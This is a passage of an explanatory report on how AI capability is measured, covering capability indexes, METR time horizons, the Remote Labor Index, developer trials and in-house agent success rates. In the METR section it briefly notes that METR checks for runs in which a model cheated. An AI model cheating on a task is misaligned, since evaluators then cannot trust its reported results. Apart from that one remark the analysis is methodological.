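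*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks where the choice of metric does not explain the jumps, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. It also criticises the numerical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify emergence. Under that test, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have counted as emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump.

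Some of the jumps also depend on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues with models of the same size but different random starting parameters. On many tasks, each model either succeeded reliably or failed completely, and larger models were more likely to succeed. The paper's own experiments used five model sizes with ten random starts each. Abilities appeared abruptly during training, when a model learned which earlier words it needed for the task. The average over many training runs could therefore rise smoothly even if every run contains a jump. The largest model in the paper's own experiments had only 410 million parameters, so the result may not apply to current models.

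A jump in an all-or-nothing score is thus weak evidence of a jump in ability, and testers should check whether partial credit shows it too. The all-or-nothing score can still be the right metric, because, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, the choice also depends on what it means to master the task. A program with nine correct steps out of ten may be useless, so the change from 11% to 90% in the all-or-nothing score is what matters to its user.

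### Whether the steps are equal

The index depends on the choice of curve in much the same way. Under the logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 88% to 95% both count as one unit of capability. Critics object that this equality comes from the formula and not from the data.

A change of variables shows that they are right. Let K = e^C be a new measure of capability and H = e^D a new measure of difficulty. Then

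σ(α(C − D)) = K^α / (K^α + H^α)

Both sides give the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could ever favour C over K. But the two scales space the models differently:

| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20.1 |

The steps between models are equal on the first scale, but on the second scale the last step is more than seven times as large as the first step. Only the order of the models is the same on both scales.

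The critics also doubt that one curve shape fits every benchmark. The calculation can separate changes in the models from changes in the tests only because it assumes that all benchmarks follow the same S-curve, shifted or stretched. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in this way. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped rising curve, the scores would at best determine how the models rank.

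The mix of tests can also affect the trend. According to Epoch AI, the highest value on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Many of the benchmarks created since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. These newer benchmarks also have steeper slopes on average than older ones. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the new tests, though we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

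### Natural units and successful predictions

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This means that on a given benchmark, each extra index point multiplies the odds (the expected score divided by its distance from 100%) by the same factor, e^α, wherever the model starts. Five points multiply the odds by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML.

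Chess ratings have equal steps in the same sense, since a 100-point lead always implies the same odds of winning. They work well because being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning games. A mathematics benchmark measures ability less directly, so equal steps in the odds of a correct answer may be unequal steps in mathematical ability.

Even if the critics are right, we can be fairly confident that one gain is larger than another when the difference is large. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65, so the second gain is about five times the first. Another reasonable curve would change that ratio, but it would have to be very different to make the first gain the larger one. Claims that progress sped up by half or slowed by a third are much less certain.

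Working time, dollars earned and errors per thousand answers are units that have a natural zero and exist outside the test. But a natural unit gives only the size of the quantity it measures, so a person who answers twice as fast as another is not necessarily twice as intelligent.

Another way to test a scale is to see whether it predicts something outside the data used to build it. Ho and colleagues compared their capability values with time horizons, METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models and used the rest to check it. The capability values accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond scores alone accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath scores accounted for more than the combined scale did, at 97%,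 but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

Combining benchmarks therefore seems to produce a better predictor than most single benchmarks do. It doesn't follow that the steps are equal. The fitted relation was

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

and it can equally be written as 0.01 × K^3.69, with the same predictions. The only reason to prefer C is that it makes the relation a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

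There would be a case for treating the index's steps as equal if many outside measures, such as the value of a model's work or its rate of mistakes in ordinary use, had simple relations to the index. Physicists settled on one scale of temperature for a similar reason, because many separate laws of heat took a simple form on it. So far the evidence for the index consists mainly of one relation, over a period when nearly every measure of AI was rising.

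### One dimension or several

The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73 (0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones). These correlations come partly from comparing old models with new ones because, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

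Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to many benchmarks. The second accounted for barely more variation than it would in random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and carrying out office tasks but weak at vision and hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is why the component was nicknamed "Claudiness".

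The analysis needed a score for every model on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models. These estimates add to the doubt about such a small component. But the component matches what Anthropic is known to have worked on, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. There may be one underlying ability that improves performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, or there may be many separate abilities that developers improve at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference would show up on tasks that no developer has trained for, where a higher index value should predict improvement only if the first explanation is right. The second component is slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its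 models equally good at mathematics. An unusual, uncontaminated test would be a better check, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its training data are secret.

Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most Claude models scored higher on the software version than on the general index and lower on the mathematics version. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the gap in mathematics was less than a point. These versions can show that a model is unusually strong in one field, but not whether AI has improved faster in mathematics than in software, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

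The choice of benchmarks can also change how two models compare. The index put GPT-6 Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two performed similarly on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*.

A single scale works much less well when it includes people. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do no better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both groups. In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI therefore built a version of the index with four abilities. In a simplified form, its formula is

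score = g + (1 − g) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where g is the score from guessing, d is the benchmark's difficulty, each θ is one of the test taker's abilities and each a is the weight of that ability on the benchmark. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and legacy question answering (older tests).

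This version predicted held-out scores better than a one-ability version did. It placed the best models above every group of people in scientific knowledge and reasoning but below human experts in fluid intelligence, a difference that a one-number index would not show.

The four abilities are much less certain than the single one, because the data covered only 6% of the possible pairs of test takers and benchmarks. At first, repeated calculations produced different sets of abilities. They agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten calculations placed the human groups differently, mainly in agentic capabilities. Current models' values for legacy question answering are especially doubtful, because nobody had run the best of these models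 on the tests that define that ability.

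## Human working time as a measure of ability

METR reports AI ability in minutes and hours of human work, whereas a point on a capability index has no meaning outside that index. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR's graph of time horizons against release dates has become one of the most widely shared charts in AI.

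### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set in its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. About four people typically attempt each task. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task length, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

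Each model attempts every task about six to eight times, using a scaffold that gives it tools. METR checks for runs in which the model cheated and counts each run as a success or a failure. It then fits this curve to the model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the same logistic function as in Epoch AI's index. The calculation estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. With a larger β, p falls faster as tasks get longer.

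The curve is easier to use in terms of odds, since it implies that

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% time horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). A model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.8 has an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 2.1 hours. On a four-hour task, its odds of success are 3^0.8, or about 2.4 to 1, a 71% chance.

| Human time for the task | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2.1 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
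|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 96% | 88% | 80% | 71% | 50% | 36% |

The same formula gives this model a 99% horizon of only about two minutes, but that number is unreliable. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, explains in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very varied tasks of each length, with almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

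### What a time horizon means

A 12-hour time horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish or fail a 12-hour task in much less time.

A long list of short jobs doesn't count as a long task. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which a thousand people could solve in parallel, and counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where fixing one problem reveals another that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

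A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of about that length, not its chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 83% of all model and task combinations had the same result on every run. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and the fitted probabilities correct. Giving a model a second try at a failed task should therefore help less than the 50% suggests.

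The people METR timed were also new to the problems. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the code might need much less time. The horizon can vary greatly with the kind of work. In 2025, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

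### The trend in successive versions

To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The line's slope gives the horizon's doubling time.

| Version | Doubling time | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, 170 tasks | about 7 months (2019 to 2025) | about 1 hour |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | 131 days (since 2023) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
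| November 2026, with new, longer tasks | about 3.6 months | 27 hours |

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it becomes about 3.3 times as long each year. If it doubles every 131 days, it becomes about seven times as long, and if it doubles every 3.6 months, about ten times as long.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. METR had warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks, so it needed new ones. The 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on new tasks that require judgement, such as designing evaluations for METR, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

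The three doubling times come from different tasks, models and periods, so the steady acceleration they seem to show may partly reflect those differences. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days with either set of tasks, although METR did not retest the three oldest models.

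The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. On the January 2026 tasks, it was 131 days for models released since 2023 but 89 days for those released since 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than 89. All these figures are well below seven months, so growth has probably been faster since 2023 than before, but they don't show that it has kept speeding up.

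### The shortage of long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for just five of these 31. A horizon of 12 hours therefore depends on a few tasks, most with estimated lengths. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

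METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the horizon for each draw. A wide interval means the result would change a lot with a different selection of tasks. Adding long tasks narrows the interval. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But timing people on long tasks takes a lot of work. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours from specialists.

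Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than estimates of one model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's result. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### The choice of curve

With few long tasks, the best models' horizons depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry (2026) changed all those failures to successes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

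The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls more slowly on long tasks and reaches 50% later. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

METR also made a mistake that had a similar effect. Until March 2026, its calculation included a term that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the term lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

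Barry tried about ten other curves and several further changes:

| Change | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | up to 35% shorter | up to 100% longer |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | about 30% shorter (0% to 60%) | about 20% longer (0% to 50%) |
| Counting all tasks over 8 hours as 8 hours | 10% to 15% shorter | less affected |
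| A different selection of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | also uncertain |

Most of the changes shorten the horizons of the best models, so METR's central estimates for them in early 2026 were probably somewhat too high. But the revised horizons generally stay within the published intervals, and Barry considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The curve that best predicted results on task families left out of the calculation had the same slope β for every model, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each one added more noise than information.

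The 80% horizons are more disputed. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are off by about a factor of ten. They also don't independently confirm the 50% horizons, because both come from a single curve with two adjustable numbers. A model that improves only on the hardest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon because its curve becomes shallower.

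### Public and private tasks

The solutions to 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so newer models might do well on those tasks by having memorized the solutions. Barry tested this by recalculating the horizons from the other 194 tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, and some went up. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. At a doubling time of 131 days, that 40% drop is equivalent to about three months of progress.

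Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts, and it had never solved one of those four. Opus 4.6 solved three of the four every time and the other in 86% of its attempts.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks. The RE-Bench problems require a model to make something run faster or work better, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other tasks of this kind. Barry therefore thinks that the high scores are legitimate and that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change a time horizon.

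This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. All five RE-Bench problems are public, so removing the public tasks also removes every task of that type. A private set of similar problems would allow a fairer test. The small changes for the other models are better evidence that memorised solutions did not create the trend in 50% horizons. The 80% horizons are less reassuring, because many recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks.

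### Errors in the human times

People differ a lot in how long they take on the same task. Barry estimates that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam are more likely to have been lucky than unlucky. Overestimating these tasks makes the best models' horizons too long.

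Barry corrects for this by adding extra random errors to the task lengths, recording how much the horizons change, and extending that relationship backwards to estimate the result with no errors. This method produced the reduction of about 30% in the table above, with its wide range.

METR also leaves out attempts in which people failed, because they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. This makes tasks look shorter than they are, since a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than six hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the LessWrong forum, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including failed attempts lengthens models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If many of the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ, horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

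Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This makes sense mathematically. If every horizon is too long by the same factor c, then

log(c × h) = log c + log h

and the whole line moves up or down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones, and even then a wide range of lengths limits the damage. METR's tasks cover a factor of about 10,000, which is roughly 13 doublings. If the error grew gradually until the longest tasks appeared twice as long as they should, it would add one doubling to the 13, and the doubling time would come out about 7% too short.

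Recent changes in speed are much harder to measure. METR's estimates rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. If the lengths of the longer tasks are wrong by a factor of two, the true number of doublings could be 1.4 or 3.4, and the doubling time 6.4 or 2.6 months. Kwa credits Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, with pointing out that such an error could have led METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

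ErnestScribbler describes another bias that nobody outside METR can test. If the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled than those who attempted the easier ones, the harder tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

METR's graph has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes takes up as much space as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Readers may assume that the two are equally large improvements. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's formula with

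log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βf(log t)

where α is the model's ability, β is the same for all models, and f is a flexible curve that turns human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine its shape, requiring only that it never falls.

They found that f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that flat range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for models, so a small improvement can lengthen the horizon greatly. For instance, a model that solves 50% of 3-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks has a horizon of 3 minutes. If it improves by four percentage points on both, its horizon becomes 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, because difficulty rises steeply again over that range.

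The previous section explained that test scores can't prove that two steps on a scale are equal in size. This result is less vulnerable to that problem, because if models succeed about equally often on 3-minute and 30-minute tasks, the two are about equally difficult for them on any reasonable scale.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families left out of the calculation, and the curves did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures of prediction error. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The two sets of curves were nearly the same for the strongest models, so the finding changes recent horizons little. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding affects what that growth means, because part of the past increase in human time came from crossing a range where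 task length barely mattered.

They also found that their estimates of ability, after a simple rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), which is closer than the match with their own corrected horizons. By assuming a straight line, METR may have measured the models' general ability on its tasks and reported it in units of time. If so, the graph is still a useful record of progress on these tasks, but the hours on its vertical axis are less accurate than they look.

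Nobody knows whether the relationship stays straight for tasks longer than those in the January 2026 set. If it flattened again at, say, 50 to 200 hours, a small gain in ability would raise horizons sharply, while a steep stretch would make horizons stall. Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty outside METR's software tasks. METR found that the two were only weakly related for questions about videos. OpenAI found no relationship between the price of a freelance programming job in SWE-Lancer and how often a model succeeded, although price should roughly reflect hours of work.

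### The case against the METR graph

In *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, 2026), Nathan Witkin objects to how people use the graph. Researchers, engineers and businesspeople often share it to suggest that AI models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The case against this conclusion is strong, and much of the evidence comes from METR's own documents.

METR's tasks leave out much of what makes jobs difficult. They come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, and they involve no collaboration. In ordinary jobs, people have to work out what their colleagues want, remember earlier decisions and produce results that no program can grade. METR agrees that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI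 are Wrong* that horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than projections from METR's graph.

METR's choice of tasks may also favour models. Like most benchmark designers, METR mainly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years, which could exclude work where progress is slow. And because a program can grade the tasks, developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on similar ones. Kwa acknowledges that to avoid this advantage, METR would have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard.

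The comparison with people also has weaknesses. The contractors lacked the background knowledge that employees have, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate the time an expert would need. Leaving out failed attempts understates it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, and a claim such as "this model can do 12 hours of an engineer's work" is much more precise than the data allow.

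Kwa's main reply is that the rate of growth matters more than any single horizon. Horizons have increased from seconds to hours, and errors of a factor of two or three are small compared with that. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this reply with respect to the human times. The reply is weaker against the objection about training. If developers train more heavily on gradable tasks every year, models will get further ahead on those tasks than on messier work, and the graph will rise faster than their ability at ordinary jobs. The graph is therefore good evidence of rapid improvement on self-contained, checkable software tasks, but much weaker evidence of how fast AI is approaching the ability to do a whole job.

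Another critic thinks METR's method understates progress. People fail long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with human success rates instead of a fixed 50%. It defines the horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. It finds that this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period.

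Much of this difference comes from the definition. Suppose the human curve stays the same, with slope β₁, and the model's has a steeper slope β₂. Each time the model's 50% horizon doubles, the crossing point doubles β₂/(β₂ − β₁) times. With slopes of 0.5 and 0.8, that is about 2.7 times, so the crossing point moves from one hour to more than six while METR's horizon only doubles. The closer the two slopes are, the faster the crossing point moves and the more it depends on small errors in either slope. The human curve is also uncertain, because it relies on the failed attempts that METR considers a poor guide to how hard the tasks are.

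## Whether test gains appear in real work

A test result has external validity if it also holds outside the test. A gain can carry over to new tasks of the same kind and still make little difference at work, because jobs involve other kinds of tasks, done under other conditions.

Most benchmarks share the limits of METR's tasks, which are self-contained, clearly stated and automatically graded. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace goals may change halfway through a task, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well. Lee expects these complications to matter more as models take on tasks that last weeks or months.

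Automatic grading also misses things that matter to the people who use the work. Tests can show that code runs correctly, but a project's maintainers also care whether they can read it and whether it fits the rest of the program. According to a METR note listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), maintainers would not merge many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

### The Remote Labor Index

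The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, is closer to paid work than most benchmarks. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as video animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

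The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or six of 240 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, or about 99 projects. The margin of error on that score is about 6 points, so luck in the choice of projects can't explain the rise. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, two leading models from September, each scored about 21%.

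This is good evidence that recent gains extend beyond answers a program can grade. But the comparison assumes the judges were equally strict on both dates, and some of the rise may come from better tools around the models.

The index samples only self-contained projects that start with a brief and end with a delivery. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires teamwork or conversations with the client, so a score of 41% doesn't mean that AI could do 41% of remote jobs. A client also can't know in advance which projects the agent will fail, so someone still has to check all of them.

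### Trials with software developers

A controlled trial can show whether people get more done with AI than without it. In METR's first such trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

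Coding scores were rising quickly at the time, so the trial was a clear case of test gains that did not help one group of skilled workers. But it is weak evidence about current models. In February 2026, METR reported new data suggesting that more recent models make developers meaningfully faster.

METR also concluded that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, and others withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the raw data probably understate the benefit. Suppose every task takes two hours without AI, and AI halves the time on half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find only 17%, and if they withhold all of them, it will find no saving.

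Many developers now run several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. A developer who supervises three agents for two hours and finishes three tasks may record two hours for each, although each took 40 minutes of their time on average.

Because some people refuse to work without AI, researchers can instead give everyone AI and vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Some used Claude Fable 5 and others the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures progress from one model to the next, but not the benefit over working without AI. The pilot also used a single task with a clear numerical goal, so it shares some of the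 limits of a benchmark.

Surveys can cover many more people, but respondents may be wrong, as the developers in the 2025 trial were about the direction of AI's effect. In a survey that METR (2026) describes, 349 technical workers reported that AI had changed the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. METR warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of this effect.

### Success rates inside AI companies

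AI companies can also record how often agents succeed at work their own employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives such figures. The table shows the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
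|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Coding agents' success varied greatly by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the rise may partly reflect better choices about what to delegate. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, the average success rate would be 52%. If three quarters of the tasks were monitoring, the same agents would average 66%.

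The bias could also go the other way. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at least one task estimated to take more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. If OpenAI's researchers have also been delegating harder tasks at each length, the table understates the improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by running the agents it used in March on the tasks from October.

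In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier report with the same main title that it had an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents working alone failed about two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the intern presumably still needs a lot of direction.

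OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. The Rundown AI puts the median use in October at $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices. The headline of Udinmwen's (2026) *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* mentions top researchers spending $23,000 a day. These figures don't show how much good research the spending produces. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. But interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement.

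Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI research and development had not significantly accelerated end to end. It found that some parts of the process were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam used data from Google and OpenAI to estimate in-house time horizons, which reflect how agents perform in actual use. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these horizons, at 80% success, were about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. Horizons estimated from benchmarks for comparable models were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, were more than 100 times as long as both in-house estimates.

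Naam concludes that the benchmark charts mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Naam also lists three objections: the index may be unsuitable, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the in-house tasks may be impossible.

Naam estimated the benchmark horizons in this comparison by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index; they are not METR measurements. The result depends heavily on which model's score is used. Using the best model on 1 September 2026 instead of comparable models gave an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours and raised the ratios to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google.

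METR's own measurements suggest a smaller gap. In November, its longest measured horizon for a public model was 27 hours at 50% success. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. At the same ratio, the November model's 80% horizon would be about 2.7 hours, which is 10 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 18 times Google's. On this rough estimate, the conversion could account for much of the 33-fold and 41-fold differences.

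Neither in-house figure includes Anthropic, whose agents may do better. Public scores give no sign of a large lead, since Anthropic's best released model was two index points behind OpenAI's in September. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude provided some of the ratings, and the percentage can't be converted into a time horizon.

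METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, which suggests that AI is useful in Anthropic's research. But the estimate uses benchmarks to measure the results of that research, so it can't show how well Claude does on messier work. The assessment drew on confidential information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

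*Impossible tasks.* An employee may ask an agent for something nobody could do, for example because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed more than 80% of the time. A simple extension of METR's curve shows how much this could matter:

p = (1 − z) × σ(β(log h − log t))

Here z is the share of impossible tasks, h is the 50% horizon on the possible ones, and the other symbols mean the same as before. If we choose a value for z and treat the two groups of tasks as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, we can solve for h and β using OpenAI's two success rates for each month.

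| Horizon on possible tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, no impossible tasks | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
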